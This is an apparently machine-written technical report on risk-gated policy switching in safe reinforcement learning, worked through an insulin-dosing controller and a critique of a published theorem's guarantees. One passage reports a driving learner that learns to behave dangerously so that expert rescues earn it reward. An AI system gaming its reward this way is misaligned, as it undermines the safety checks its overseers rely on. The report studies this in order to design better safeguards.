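# Risk-gated policy switching with high-probability guarantees

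## What is a risk-gated policy?

A risk-gated policy is a rule that makes an automated controller check each action before carrying it out. One part of the controller proposes the action with the highest expected reward. The gate compares an estimate of that action's risk with a fixed limit, allows the action if the estimate is low enough, and otherwise substitutes another. Engineers use such gates when a controller has learned its behaviour from data and performs well on average, but is too complex for anyone to prove that each of its actions is safe. The subject is part of safe reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn by trial and error without doing damage, and it borrows a good deal from flight control and industrial automation.

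### An insulin controller

In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a risk gate on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Every three minutes, a device receives a reading from a glucose sensor and gives the patient no insulin, a small dose or a large dose.

The device's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations so far into a dose. After each dose, the device receives a *reward*, a number that falls as glucose drifts away from its target range. It uses many such rewards to learn a better policy, which in reinforcement learning usually means one that maximises expected reward, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Insulin acts with a delay, so the reward over the next three minutes is a poor guide to choosing a dose. The device therefore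 relies on a *value function*, which gives the expected total reward from giving a particular dose now and following the policy afterwards, with distant rewards discounted. A critic, a model that learns from past experience, supplies these values. The *unconstrained policy* picks the dose with the highest value without separately checking its risk.

A *safety violation* is an event that the designer wants to exclude or make rare. Liu and colleagues define it in their theory as a glucose level below a set floor at the next step, and in their experiments they report the time patients spend below 70 milligrams per decilitre. Too little insulin raises glucose and lowers the reward but never counts as a violation, so a gate with this definition will tend to push the device towards smaller doses.

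The device also works under *partial observation*, meaning that its reading does not show everything that matters, such as how much of the last meal the body has yet to absorb or how much of the last dose has yet to act. The textbook remedy is to maintain a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden conditions, and to plan with it. This requires a model of how the hidden conditions develop, which designers often lack. It also takes computing time. The belief-based planner that Liu and colleagues ran took about 62 milliseconds per decision, against 4 for their own controller. That difference hardly matters for a device that acts every three minutes, so the missing model is the better reason for a shortcut. Their controller summarises the last 24 minutes of readings and doses and predicts from that summary whether a given dose is likely to cause a violation soon.

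### The gate as a rule

The *true risk* of a dose, written ρ, is the actual probability that it leads to a violation, given everything that has happened so far. Nobody can observe it. The *estimated risk*, ρ̂, is the prediction of a model trained on past cases labeled by whether a violation followed. The gate uses only the estimate, which can differ from the true risk even with more careful training. For example, two afternoons whose last 24 minutes look alike get the same estimate, even if earlier readings point to a heavy lunch on one and no lunch on the other.

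The *risk threshold*, τ, is the largest risk the designer tolerates for a single decision. The *empirical safety margin* is τ minus the estimated risk of the action that the unconstrained policy proposes. It is positive when the proposal passes with room to spare and negative when it fails. The rule itself is short:

1. Keep every action whose estimated risk is at most τ.
2. If any action remains, take the one with the highest value.
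3. If none remains, take the action with the lowest estimated risk.

Let Q(a) be the value of action a, and let A = {a : ρ̂(a) ≤ τ} be the set of admissible actions. The gated policy chooses the action in A with the highest Q(a). If A is empty, it chooses the action with the lowest ρ̂(a). The table below illustrates the rule with invented numbers and τ = 0.10. Each cell under a dose gives its value, then its estimated risk.

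| Glucose | No dose | Small dose | Large dose | Proposed | Margin | Given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and steady | 2; 0.01 | 5; 0.02 | 9; 0.04 | Large | 0.06 | Large |
| Rising after a meal | 4; 0.02 | 7; 0.08 | 9; 0.30 | Large | −0.20 | Small |
| Falling | 5; 0.12 | 6; 0.35 | 3; 0.60 | Small | −0.25 | None |

When glucose is high and steady, the gated and unconstrained policies give the same dose. This is called *agreement*. In the other two situations, the gate replaces the proposed dose, which is called *intervention*. The *fallback policy* is whatever acts after the gate refuses a dose. Here it gives the best dose that still qualifies, or the least risky dose if none does. In other designs it is a separate controller, whose requirements depend on whole runs. The bottom row also shows that the rule cannot always keep the estimated risk below the threshold. Giving no insulin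 has an estimated risk of 0.12, which is above the threshold, but the device does it because the other doses have higher estimated risks. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem on when agreement and intervention are certain, with conditions that depend on how much ρ̂ can differ from ρ.

In practice the threshold applies to a risk score, which is a plain probability only in the theory. They describe the predictor's output as the "likelihood or severity" of entering an unsafe region, so the default threshold of 0.25 in their glucose experiments does not necessarily mean that the policy allows a one-in-four chance of dangerously low glucose.

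### From backup controllers to learned critics

Control engineers paired trusted controllers with untrusted ones long before anyone gated a learned policy. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which was designed to let factories replace control software while the plant kept running. A trusted safety unit could take over if the new software was faulty. In one demonstration, audience members could put arbitrary bugs into the program that balanced an inverted pendulum, and the control did not get worse. The switching rule in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. The paper's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which should fly within the limits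 that its secondary controller, derived from the well-understood control laws of the 747, can handle. The primary controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system pulled an F-16 out of a dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground in May 2016, after the student pilot had lost consciousness in a turn.

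Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to learning agents. Their shield needs a coarse model of the environment and a formal specification, such as a rule that an open valve stays open for at least three seconds. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or corrects an unsafe choice afterwards. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, needed neither the specification nor the model. Starting from recorded examples of violations, they trained a safety critic to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation and a recovery policy to reduce it. When the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. This is effectively a risk gate, though it estimates risk further ahead than the insulin controller does and switches to a second policy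 instead of taking the best remaining dose. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, switch to a fallback policy based on the ordinary value estimate. Their method aims to reach a goal and stay there, and does not address preventing violations.

### Hard gates, soft gates and constrained training

The rule in the insulin example is a *hard gate*, which either allows an action or refuses it, and a high value cannot reverse a refusal. Designers often use such an external filter when a limit must hold at every instant, because these limits are difficult to teach through reward, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) observes. The drawback is that near the threshold, a tiny error in the risk estimate can change the outcome, since a dose with an estimated risk of 0.099 passes and one with 0.101 fails.

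A *soft gate* lowers an action's value as its risk rises and leaves the choice open. Liu and colleagues train several critics, five by default, and take the highest and the lowest of their values for each action, Q⁺ and Q⁻. The gated value lies between them:

Q_gate(a) = (1 − ρ̂(a)) · Q⁺(a) + ρ̂(a) · Q⁻(a)

Suppose the critics value the large dose between 4 and 10. At an estimated risk of 0.1 its gated value is 9.4, and at 0.5 it is 7. A risky dose is still chosen if its lowest value is higher than the value of every alternative. If the critics all give the same value, Q⁺ and Q⁻ are equal and the risk has no effect. The soft gate therefore only guards against actions that are both risky and of uncertain value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes another soft design. Ordinary shields class an action in a given state as safe or unsafe, but this one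 treats safety as a probability, in a form that standard learning algorithms can train through.

*Constrained training* puts the risk into the objective while the agent is still learning. The usual problem is to maximise expected return subject to a limit C on some expected cost. A common way to solve it is to maximise

return − λ · (cost − C)

where the multiplier λ grows while the cost exceeds its limit and shrinks, down to zero at the least, while the cost stays below it. The trained policy then runs with no check on its individual actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) files methods of this type under "soft constraints", a different use of the word from the soft gate, and notes that they leave the agent free to explore every action regardless of safety.

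Thananjeyan and colleagues used a safety critic to decide when to switch policies, and they cite earlier work that used a similar critic to alter the training objective. Across six simulated tasks, they found that their method traded violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the best of five methods that included safety in the objective or the reward. This favours keeping safety separate from the task objective, at least for robots learning to navigate and handle objects.

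However, a gate can create a problem that only training solves. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) let an expert policy take over whenever the learner chose an action the expert would rarely choose. Without a further constraint, the learner can come to drive dangerously all the time, because the expert's rescues earn it a high reward. They therefore limited the expected number of interventions during training. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) also recommends combining a hard filter when the system acts with softer pressure towards safety while it learns. The insulin controller follows this pattern. It subtracts a multiple of the estimated risk from the reward during training, ranks doses by their soft-gated value, and applies the hard gate last.

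### How strong is the guarantee?

A hard gate does not by itself give a hard guarantee, because it can be only as reliable as the estimate it uses. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes levels of safety that differ in what is guaranteed and in what, if anything, the guarantee is averaged over.

The strongest guarantee is that a constraint holds at every time step, under every disturbance that the model of the system allows, however unlikely. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues offers this guarantee if its model of the environment is conservative, meaning that the model includes everything the real environment can do. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees from a model become invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. For the insulin device, this guarantee would require firm bounds on how much any meal or bout of exercise can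 change glucose within the next few readings.

Constrained training typically gives a much weaker guarantee, that the expected total of violations over a run stays below a limit. This expectation is an average over runs that differ in their starting condition, disturbances and any random choices the policy makes. The device makes 480 decisions a day, one every three minutes. If the limit is an average of one low reading per day, a device that produces one low reading every day meets it. So does a device that produces none for 29 days and then keeps the patient low for 30 readings in a row, an hour and a half, on the thirtieth. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) argues that limiting expected cumulative cost is an indirect and often ineffective way to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

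A guarantee that something holds with high probability falls between these, and it matters which probability is meant. In Brunke and colleagues' version, each constraint must hold at each time step with at least a stated probability. The randomness comes from disturbances, such as what the patient ate and how the body responds. The threshold τ in a risk gate is a limit of this type, since it concerns the next glucose level given the record so far.

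The guarantee for the risk gate adds a second probability, the *failure probability* δ, which comes from the random draw of the training data. Liu and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated and true risks differ by at most an *error bound* ε for all situations and doses at once. If a hundred clinics each collected a dataset of the same size from the same kind of patients and fit the same model, then with δ = 0.05 we would expect about 95 or more to get a model that is accurate to within ε everywhere. The others might get a model that is badly wrong somewhere, and that error would persist across patients and days until someone retrained the model. A clinic cannot tell from the guarantee alone which group it is in. Violations can occur even when the model is accurate to within ε. For example, if τ = 0.10 and ε = 0.03, a dose that passes the gate can still have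 a true risk of 0.13.

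## When does the gate follow the unconstrained policy, and when must it intervene?

A risk gate can err by letting through a dose that is too risky or by replacing one that was safe. Liu and colleagues prove, in a theorem titled "Risk-Gated Policy Dynamics", that both mistakes can occur only when the dose's true risk is close to the threshold τ. If the true risk is far enough below τ, the gated policy gives the same dose as the unconstrained policy. If it is far enough above τ, the gated policy gives a different dose. The error bound ε determines how far from τ the risk must be.

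### The assumptions and the theorem

Let u be the dose that the unconstrained policy proposes and g the dose that the gated policy gives. As before, Q(a) is the value of dose a, and a dose is admissible if its estimated risk is at most τ. The theorem has three main assumptions:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated risk ρ̂ and the true risk ρ differ by at most ε, for every situation and every dose at once.
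2. No other dose has as high a value as u.
3. At least one dose has an estimated risk below τ.

The error bound has to cover every situation and dose because nobody knows in advance which dose the unconstrained policy will propose. An estimate that was accurate on average could still be far too low for the doses that look most rewarding. The second assumption deals with ties. If two admissible doses shared the highest value, the two policies might break the tie differently and disagree for a reason unrelated to safety.

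Liu and colleagues also assume that values and estimated risks change smoothly with the dose, over a range that includes its endpoints. Without these assumptions, a pump that can deliver any amount might have no best admissible dose, a problem that cannot arise for a device with only three doses. For example, if value and estimated risk both rose with the dose and the gate allowed only estimates strictly below τ, then for any admissible dose, a slightly larger one would be better and still admissible.

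Finally, both policies must rank doses by the same values. Otherwise they could choose differently even when every dose was admissible.

The theorem has two parts:

- **Agreement.** If the empirical safety margin τ − ρ̂(u) is greater than ε, then g = u.
- **Intervention.** If the true risk ρ(u) is greater than τ + ε, then g ≠ u and ρ(g) ≤ τ + ε.

Both parts hold whenever the error bound holds, so they hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Liu and colleagues state them as conditional probabilities, which are harder to prove. Because δ concerns the training data, it does not add up over the device's 480 daily decisions.

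The device can compute the margin, so it can check the condition for agreement before it gives a dose. The condition for intervention, however, depends on the true risk, which nobody can observe.

### Why the gate agrees

Suppose that the margin is greater than ε.

1. By the definition of the margin, ρ̂(u) < τ − ε.
2. Since ε is never negative, ρ̂(u) < τ, so u is admissible.
3. By assumption 2, Q(u) > Q(a) for every other dose a.
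4. This includes every other admissible dose, so u has the highest value among the admissible doses, and g = u.

The last step holds because the best option in a set is also the best in any subset that contains it.

None of these steps uses the error bound. Step 2 only requires ρ̂(u) ≤ τ, so the gate is certain to agree with the unconstrained policy whenever the margin is zero or more, however bad the risk estimate is. For example, if a predictor estimated zero risk for every dose, the gate would agree every time.

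A margin greater than ε tells us something else, which takes one more step:

5. If the error bound holds, ρ(u) ≤ ρ̂(u) + ε < τ.

The dose is therefore truly safe by the designer's standard, and it is also the dose the unconstrained policy selected. This is the valuable part of the result and the only part that requires an accurate estimate.

Liu and colleagues' rule admits every dose with an estimated risk of at most τ, so the policies agree even when the margin is between zero and ε, where the evidence for safety is weaker. The paper describes the condition on the margin as a statistical test that ensures the policies agree only when the evidence for safety outweighs the noise in the estimate. That description fits a stricter gate, which subtracts ε from the threshold.

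### Why the gate must intervene

Now suppose that the true risk of the proposed dose is greater than τ + ε, and that the error bound holds.

1. The estimate can be too low by at most ε, so ρ̂(u) ≥ ρ(u) − ε.
2. Since ρ(u) > τ + ε, it follows that ρ̂(u) > τ, so u is not admissible.
3. By assumption 3, some other dose is admissible. The gated policy chooses among the admissible doses, so g ≠ u.
4. Since g is admissible, ρ̂(g) ≤ τ.
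5. The estimate for g can also be too low by at most ε, so ρ(g) ≤ τ + ε.

Step 2 shows that a negative margin makes the gate deviate. A high true risk matters only because it forces the estimate above the threshold. As long as some other dose is admissible, the gated policy departs from the unconstrained one exactly when the margin is negative.

Both conclusions can fail when no dose is admissible. The gate then selects the dose with the lowest estimated risk, which can be the dose it has just rejected. This would have happened in the earlier example with falling glucose if giving no insulin had also had the highest value. The true risk of this fallback dose can also exceed τ + ε.

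When the theorem guarantees intervention, the replacement is less risky than the proposed dose, because ρ(g) ≤ τ + ε < ρ(u). The gate can also intervene when the proposed dose's true risk is closer to τ, but then the replacement is not guaranteed to be less risky.

### Four zones of the margin

The two derivations divide the possible margins into four zones. The entries in the last column of the table apply if the error bound holds, and those in the second column apply if some dose is admissible.

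| Margin | Gated policy | True risk of the proposed dose |
|---|---|---|
| Above ε | Agrees | Below τ |
| 0 to ε | Agrees | At most τ + ε, so possibly too high |
| −ε to 0 | Intervenes | Above τ − ε, so possibly acceptable |
| Below −ε | Intervenes | Above τ |

Testing laboratories face the same problem when they use inexact instruments to decide whether a product meets a limit. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the worldwide association of laboratory accreditation bodies, describes four verdicts. A measurement is a "pass" if it is below the limit by more than a set amount, called the guard band, and a "conditional pass" if it is below the limit by less than that. A measurement above the limit is a "conditional fail" if it is inside the guard band on that side and a "fail" if it is beyond it. With a guard band of ε, these verdicts correspond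 to the four zones. A laboratory can report a conditional pass and let the customer decide what to do. The insulin device has to act at once, so it treats a conditional pass as a pass and a conditional fail as a fail.

A designer might also sort proposals by their true risk before anyone uses the device. If the true risk of the proposed dose is at most τ − ε, its estimate is at most τ, so the gate is certain to follow the unconstrained policy. If the true risk is above τ + ε, the gate always intervenes. Liu and colleagues call the range between these limits the "gray zone", where either can happen.

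A trained model treats the same readings and doses the same way every time, so the gate does not behave randomly. But if two clinics trained their models on different data, one model might slightly overestimate the risk of a dose in the gray zone and block it, while the other might slightly underestimate the risk and allow it.

The theorem compares the two policies at a single moment, given the same record so far. Once the gate replaces a dose, the patient's glucose changes, and later decisions start from readings that the unconstrained policy would not have produced. Glucose over the day can therefore be quite different under the two policies, even if they agree at 99 decisions out of 100.

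### A worked example

Take the default threshold from the glucose experiments, τ = 0.25, and treat it as a plain probability. Suppose that the clinic trained its model on n = 1,000 labeled cases and accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.05. The formula that Liu and colleagues offer for the error bound gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) = √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043

This formula bounds the error in a single estimated probability, and a bound that covered all situations at once would be larger. The example below takes 0.043 as given and uses four proposals made at different times. In each case, at least one other dose is admissible.

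| Estimated risk | Margin | Range of the true risk | Gated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.107 to 0.193 | Agrees |
| 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.187 to 0.273 | Agrees |
| 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.227 to 0.313 | Intervenes |
| 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.257 to 0.343 | Intervenes |

The dose with an estimate of 0.15 is clearly acceptable, since even the top of its range is below 0.25.

The patient also gets the dose with an estimate of 0.23, but its true risk could be as high as 0.273. The theorem doesn't give the probability that the true risk exceeds 0.25, because it bounds the size of the error without describing how errors are distributed within that bound. Laboratories can estimate such a probability because they usually assume that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, ILAC notes, a product whose measurement falls exactly on the limit has a 50% chance of being over it.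 There is no comparable assumption for a learned risk estimate, which may well tend to be too high or too low for a particular kind of patient or meal.

When the estimated risk is 0.27, the gate replaces a dose that may have been fine, whereas at 0.30 the dose was certainly too risky, since even the bottom of the range is above 0.25. The intervention part of the theorem may still not cover the second case, because it requires a true risk above τ + ε, or 0.293, and the true risk here could be 0.26. Only an estimate above τ + 2ε, about 0.336, would be enough to establish that the true risk was above 0.293. The gate intervenes at 0.30 anyway because the margin is negative. The four zones therefore give more information about a particular decision than the theorem does.

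The replacement can be riskier than the action the gate refused. Suppose the gate refuses a dose with an estimated risk of 0.27 and gives one with an estimate of 0.24. The true risks could be 0.23 for the refused dose and 0.28 for its replacement, with both estimates within the error bound. The error bound rules this out only if the estimates differ by at least 2ε, about 0.086. With insulin, biology usually rules it out even when the estimates are closer, since a smaller dose should not make low glucose more likely. When a robot has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, neither side is known in advance to be safer.

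### A stricter gate

A designer who does not want to tolerate a true risk of 0.273 can include the error bound in the rule and admit a dose only if

ρ̂(a) + ε ≤ τ

If the error bound holds, every dose that passes has a true risk of at most τ, because ρ(a) ≤ ρ̂(a) + ε ≤ τ. Of the four doses in the example, only the one with an estimate of 0.15 passes.

This stricter gate is the plain gate with a threshold of τ − ε, so the earlier results carry over once τ − ε takes the place of τ. In the example:

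| | Plain gate: ρ̂ ≤ τ | Stricter gate: ρ̂ + ε ≤ τ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimated risk admitted | 0.25 | 0.207 |
| Agreement certain for true risk up to | 0.207 | 0.164 |
| Intervention certain for true risk above | 0.293 | 0.25 |
| Highest true risk of an admitted dose | 0.293 | 0.25 |

The uncertain zone is 2ε wide, or about 0.086, for both gates. The stricter gate shifts the zone to lower risks, so its only mistakes while the bound holds are unnecessary refusals. For example, a dose with a true risk of 0.20 is certain to pass the plain gate, but the stricter gate may refuse it.

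The stricter gate also makes the third assumption harder to satisfy, since some dose must now have an estimated risk of at most 0.207. If none does, the device falls back on the dose with the lowest estimate, whose true risk may well be above τ. The claim that the stricter gate never gives a dose with a true risk above τ therefore holds only if some dose passes or the fallback is safe for other reasons.

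Two recent systems use gates of this kind, although neither limits the risk of a single action. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that monitors classifiers whose incoming data gradually change after deployment. The controller obtains the correct answers for a random sample of the most recent predictions and calculates the error rate. It then adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. If the total is within the limit, the classifier keeps running, with minor corrections such as recalibration. Otherwise, the controller makes the classifier abstain or hand its cases over, and moves towards retraining it or restoring an earlier version.

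They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this fallback starts at every time step where the true error rate in the recent window is above the limit. This corresponds to the stricter gate always intervening above τ. They do not prove a counterpart to agreement, and a classifier that is performing well can still fail the check if the sample is small. Their limit is also what this report calls a *risk budget*, α, the largest average risk tolerated over a population of decisions. A window can satisfy this limit even if some of its individual predictions are very likely to be wrong.

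*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) uses a stricter gate while a robot is still learning. Before each action, the algorithm adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, assuming a conservative policy takes over right after the proposed action. If the total is below a budget, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the conservative policy acts. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every learning episode, provided the conservative policy is safe to begin with and the model's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

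This design improves on the simple rule ρ̂ + ε ≤ τ. The conservative policy is always available, so the system never has to fall back on the least bad of several refused actions. The allowance for error also varies with the situation. It is large where the robot has little experience and small where it has a lot, whereas a single ε must be large enough everywhere to cover the least familiar situation. An insulin device with a single ε would be as cautious on an ordinary morning, with thousands of similar mornings in its data, as during a marathon.

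An overly cautious estimate of harm can make the gate useless. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports simulations of several guardrails that reject actions whose estimated probability of harm is too high. One rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths but little reward. Raising the rejection threshold did not solve the problem, because the estimates tended to be higher than the true probability of harm.

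This trade-off is unavoidable with only two outcomes and the same quality of measurement. ILAC points out that a guard band that reduces false acceptances always increases false rejections. Where to put the guard band depends on which mistake is worse. In ILAC's example of speeding tickets, the police need to be highly confident that a driver exceeded the limit, so the guard band goes above the limit and drivers who are only slightly over it get the benefit of the doubt. A risk gate built like this would admit estimates up to τ + ε. While the bound held, it would never refuse a dose with a true risk of τ or less, but it could allow one with a true risk of up to 0.336. The opposite choice seems right for insulin, because a patient can have a little more three minutes later, but a dose that was too large can't be removed.

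### How the uncertain zone shrinks

More data can reduce the mistakes in both directions. As ε approaches zero, the plain gate's gray zone, from τ − ε to τ + ε, shrinks toward τ, and so does the stricter gate's uncertain zone, from τ − 2ε to τ. With 100,000 labeled cases instead of 1,000, the same formula gives ε ≈ 0.0043. The plain gate's zone then runs from about 0.246 to 0.254 and the stricter gate's from about 0.241 to 0.25, so the choice between them hardly matters. However, more data may not bring ε down to zero for a predictor that sees only the last 24 minutes.

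A dose leaves the gray zone once ε is smaller than the distance d between its true risk and the threshold τ. This takes more than ln(2/δ) / 2d² cases, so a dose ten times closer to the threshold needs a hundred times as much data. With δ = 0.05, about 185 cases are enough at a distance of 0.10, about 4,600 at 0.02, and about 18,400 at 0.01.

This inverse-square cost is not peculiar to the formula. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, study a learner that has to sort several options by whether their average outcome is above or below a threshold, using a fixed number of noisy samples. Mistakes about options within a chosen distance w of the threshold do not count, much as the theorem for the risk gate leaves the gray zone open. They show that the probability of a mistake falls roughly exponentially with T/H, where T is the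 number of samples and

H = Σ 1 / (dᵢ + w)²

Here dᵢ is the distance of option i from the threshold, and the sum runs over all options. They also prove that no method can do much better, even one that knows all the distances in advance. Options close to the threshold contribute most to H, so they largely determine how many samples the learner needs.

The learner can still choose its samples well. At each step, the algorithm of Locatelli and colleagues adds w to each option's estimated distance from the threshold, multiplies the sum by the square root of the number of times that option has been sampled, and samples the option with the smallest result. Clear cases soon drop out, and most samples go to close ones. The drift controller of Lamaakal and colleagues follows a similar principle and requests more labels when its allowance for error is large compared with the remaining margin. An insulin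 device is less free to test close cases, because the direct way to learn more about a dose that may be unsafe is to give it to a patient.

Liu and colleagues conclude that with unlimited data, the gate follows the unconstrained policy whenever the true risk is at most τ and intervenes whenever it is higher. This is right except when a dose's true risk is exactly τ. The estimated risk can then fall slightly above or below τ however much data the clinic collects, so the gate may either follow the policy or intervene. This exception does no harm because the designer has declared a risk of τ tolerable.

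With limited data, the number of doubtful decisions depends on how often the unconstrained policy proposes doses with a risk close to τ. ILAC makes the same point about customers who maintain their instruments so well that few come near the limit, which makes wrong verdicts less likely. If 5% of the insulin device's proposals had a true risk between 0.207 and 0.293, the theorem would not determine the gate's response for about 24 of its 480 daily decisions. If the policy almost never proposed a dose in that range, a model trained on 1,000 cases would separate safe from unsafe proposals nearly as well as one trained on 100,000.

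## Do the proof and the published tests support the guarantee?

The proof supports a somewhat weaker guarantee than the one Liu and colleagues state. Their experiments show that a controller with a risk gate can perform well in simulation, but do not test the guarantee. Liu and colleagues also ran a different controller from the one they analysed.

### A missing step in the proof

Liu and colleagues state the intervention guarantee as a conditional probability. Given that the unconstrained policy proposes a dose with a true risk above τ + ε, the gate replaces it with a dose whose risk is at most τ + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof assumes that the error bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and shows that the gate makes this replacement whenever the bound holds. This limits how often the gate fails across all possible training datasets, but not across only those that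 lead to an unsafe proposal, because the error bound could fail more often among them.

Suppose δ = 0.05 and a hundred clinics each train a device on their own data. At four of them, the data happen to include almost no afternoons when a patient exercised after a large dose. The value function learns that a large dose works well in the afternoon, and the risk model, trained on the same data, estimates the dose's risk at 0.10 when the true risk is 0.40. With τ = 0.25, the gate allows the dose. At the other 96 clinics, the error bound holds and the policy proposes a safe dose.

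The error bound holds at 96% of clinics, which meets the 95% required by δ = 0.05. But the policy makes an unsafe proposal at only four clinics, and the gate doesn't intervene at any of them. The probability of intervention given an unsafe proposal is therefore 0, whereas the theorem guarantees at least 0.95.

This kind of coincidence is plausible because Liu and colleagues train the risk predictor and the critics jointly on the same recorded transitions, so a single gap in the data can cause errors in both.

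Prediction intervals have the same problem. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues describe a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients.

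The agreement part of the theorem still holds because it doesn't depend on the error bound. But the conclusion that a dose with a margin above ε is safe can fail. At the four clinics, the margin is 0.15, well above the 0.043 in the earlier example, yet the dose's true risk is 0.40.

### What the proof does establish

The repair is to state a single probability over the draw of the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, both parts of the theorem then hold for every history at once, and so does the conclusion that a dose with a margin above ε is safe, provided that some dose is admissible. This result is strong in that, at a clinic where the error bound holds, the gate stops every proposal with a risk above τ + ε, including those in rare situations. But someone who learns that a device has made an unsafe proposal can no longer assume a 95% chance that the gate stopped it, because the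 unsafe proposal may itself be a sign that the clinic had bad data.

A weaker conditional statement is still available. Let U be the event that the proposed dose has a true risk above τ + ε, and let F be the event that the error bound fails. Then

P(F | U) = P(F and U) / P(U) ≤ P(F) / P(U) ≤ δ / P(U)

Barber and colleagues use the same argument for groups of patients. With δ = 0.05, the conditional failure rate would be at most 10% if half of all training datasets led to an unsafe proposal, and at most 25% if a fifth did. If 4% did, the formula would give 1.25, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 1. The conditional guarantee is weakest for an unconstrained policy that is rarely unsafe, the kind a designer would hope to start with.

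A clinic could compensate by choosing a smaller δ. To keep the conditional failure rate at 5% when P(U) is 4%, it needs δ = 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. In the formula from the earlier example, this raises ε from 0.043 to 0.059 with 1,000 cases. The clinic could instead keep ε at 0.043 by collecting about 1,900 cases. These increases are modest because δ enters the formula only through a logarithm. Barber and colleagues found that the equivalent step has a much larger effect on prediction intervals, which can become extremely wide. The harder problem is that the clinic doesn't know P(U), since nobody observes the true risk.

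The original conditional statement is correct if U is independent of the data that trained the risk model, because learning that a proposal is unsafe then reveals nothing about whether the error bound holds. A designer could try to arrange this by training the value function and the risk model on different patients. The value function would also have to omit the penalty for estimated risk that Liu and colleagues include. Independence would still hold only for a record fixed in advance, because once the device is running, the record depends on which doses the gate has allowed and therefore on the risk model. The version that covers every history at once avoids this problem.

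*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) had already stated this kind of guarantee correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, an algorithm must return a solution that satisfies the user's safety constraint. One of the paper's algorithms picks a candidate solution using 20% of the data and tests its safety on the remaining 80%, so the choice of candidate cannot depend on chance features of the test data. Another algorithm, for a short list of candidates, divides δ among them so that all the bounds hold at once.

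### The tested controller ranks doses differently

The theorem also assumes that both policies rank doses by the same idealised value function, which solves the planning problem exactly. The controller Liu and colleagues tested instead ranks doses by the soft-gated value, which mixes the highest and lowest of five critics' values.

They justify the mix with a separate result, Proposition 2, which treats each critic's value as the ideal value plus a random error. The errors are independent, stay within fixed limits and can fall on either side of zero. The proposition has three parts:

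1. The ideal value probably lies between the lowest and the highest critic. It falls outside only if all the critics err in the same direction, and this becomes exponentially less likely as their number grows.
2. With many critics, the highest approaches the ideal value plus the largest possible error, e⁺. The lowest approaches the ideal value plus the most negative possible error, e⁻.
3. The soft-gated value therefore approaches Q(a) + (1 − ρ̂(a)) · e⁺ + ρ̂(a) · e⁻.

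If five critics err independently and each is as likely to be too high as too low, the ideal value of a given dose falls outside their range with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. If each critic is too high 80% of the time, the probability is about 33%. Both figures are probably too low, because critics that learn from the same recorded cases will tend to make the same mistakes.

The third part shows that the soft-gated value does not approach the ideal value as the designer adds critics. The remaining shift can reverse the ranking of two doses. Suppose τ = 0.25, so both doses in the table are admissible, and the critics' errors reach 0.5 in either direction.

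| | Dose A | Dose B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal value | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Highest critic | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Lowest critic | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Soft-gated value | 0.80 × 2.5 + 0.20 × 1.5 = 2.30 | 0.95 × 2.4 + 0.05 × 1.4 = 2.35 |

The unconstrained policy proposes dose A, which has the higher ideal value. Its margin is 0.05, more than the 0.043 in the earlier example. According to the theorem, the gated policy should therefore also give dose A, but the tested controller gives dose B.

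When the critics' errors have the same range for every dose, the soft-gated value puts doses in the same order as the ideal value minus w · ρ̂(a), where w = e⁺ − e⁻ is the width of that range. In the example w is 1, so dose A drops to 1.80 and dose B to 1.85. Two doses swap order whenever their difference in ideal value is smaller than w times their difference in risk.

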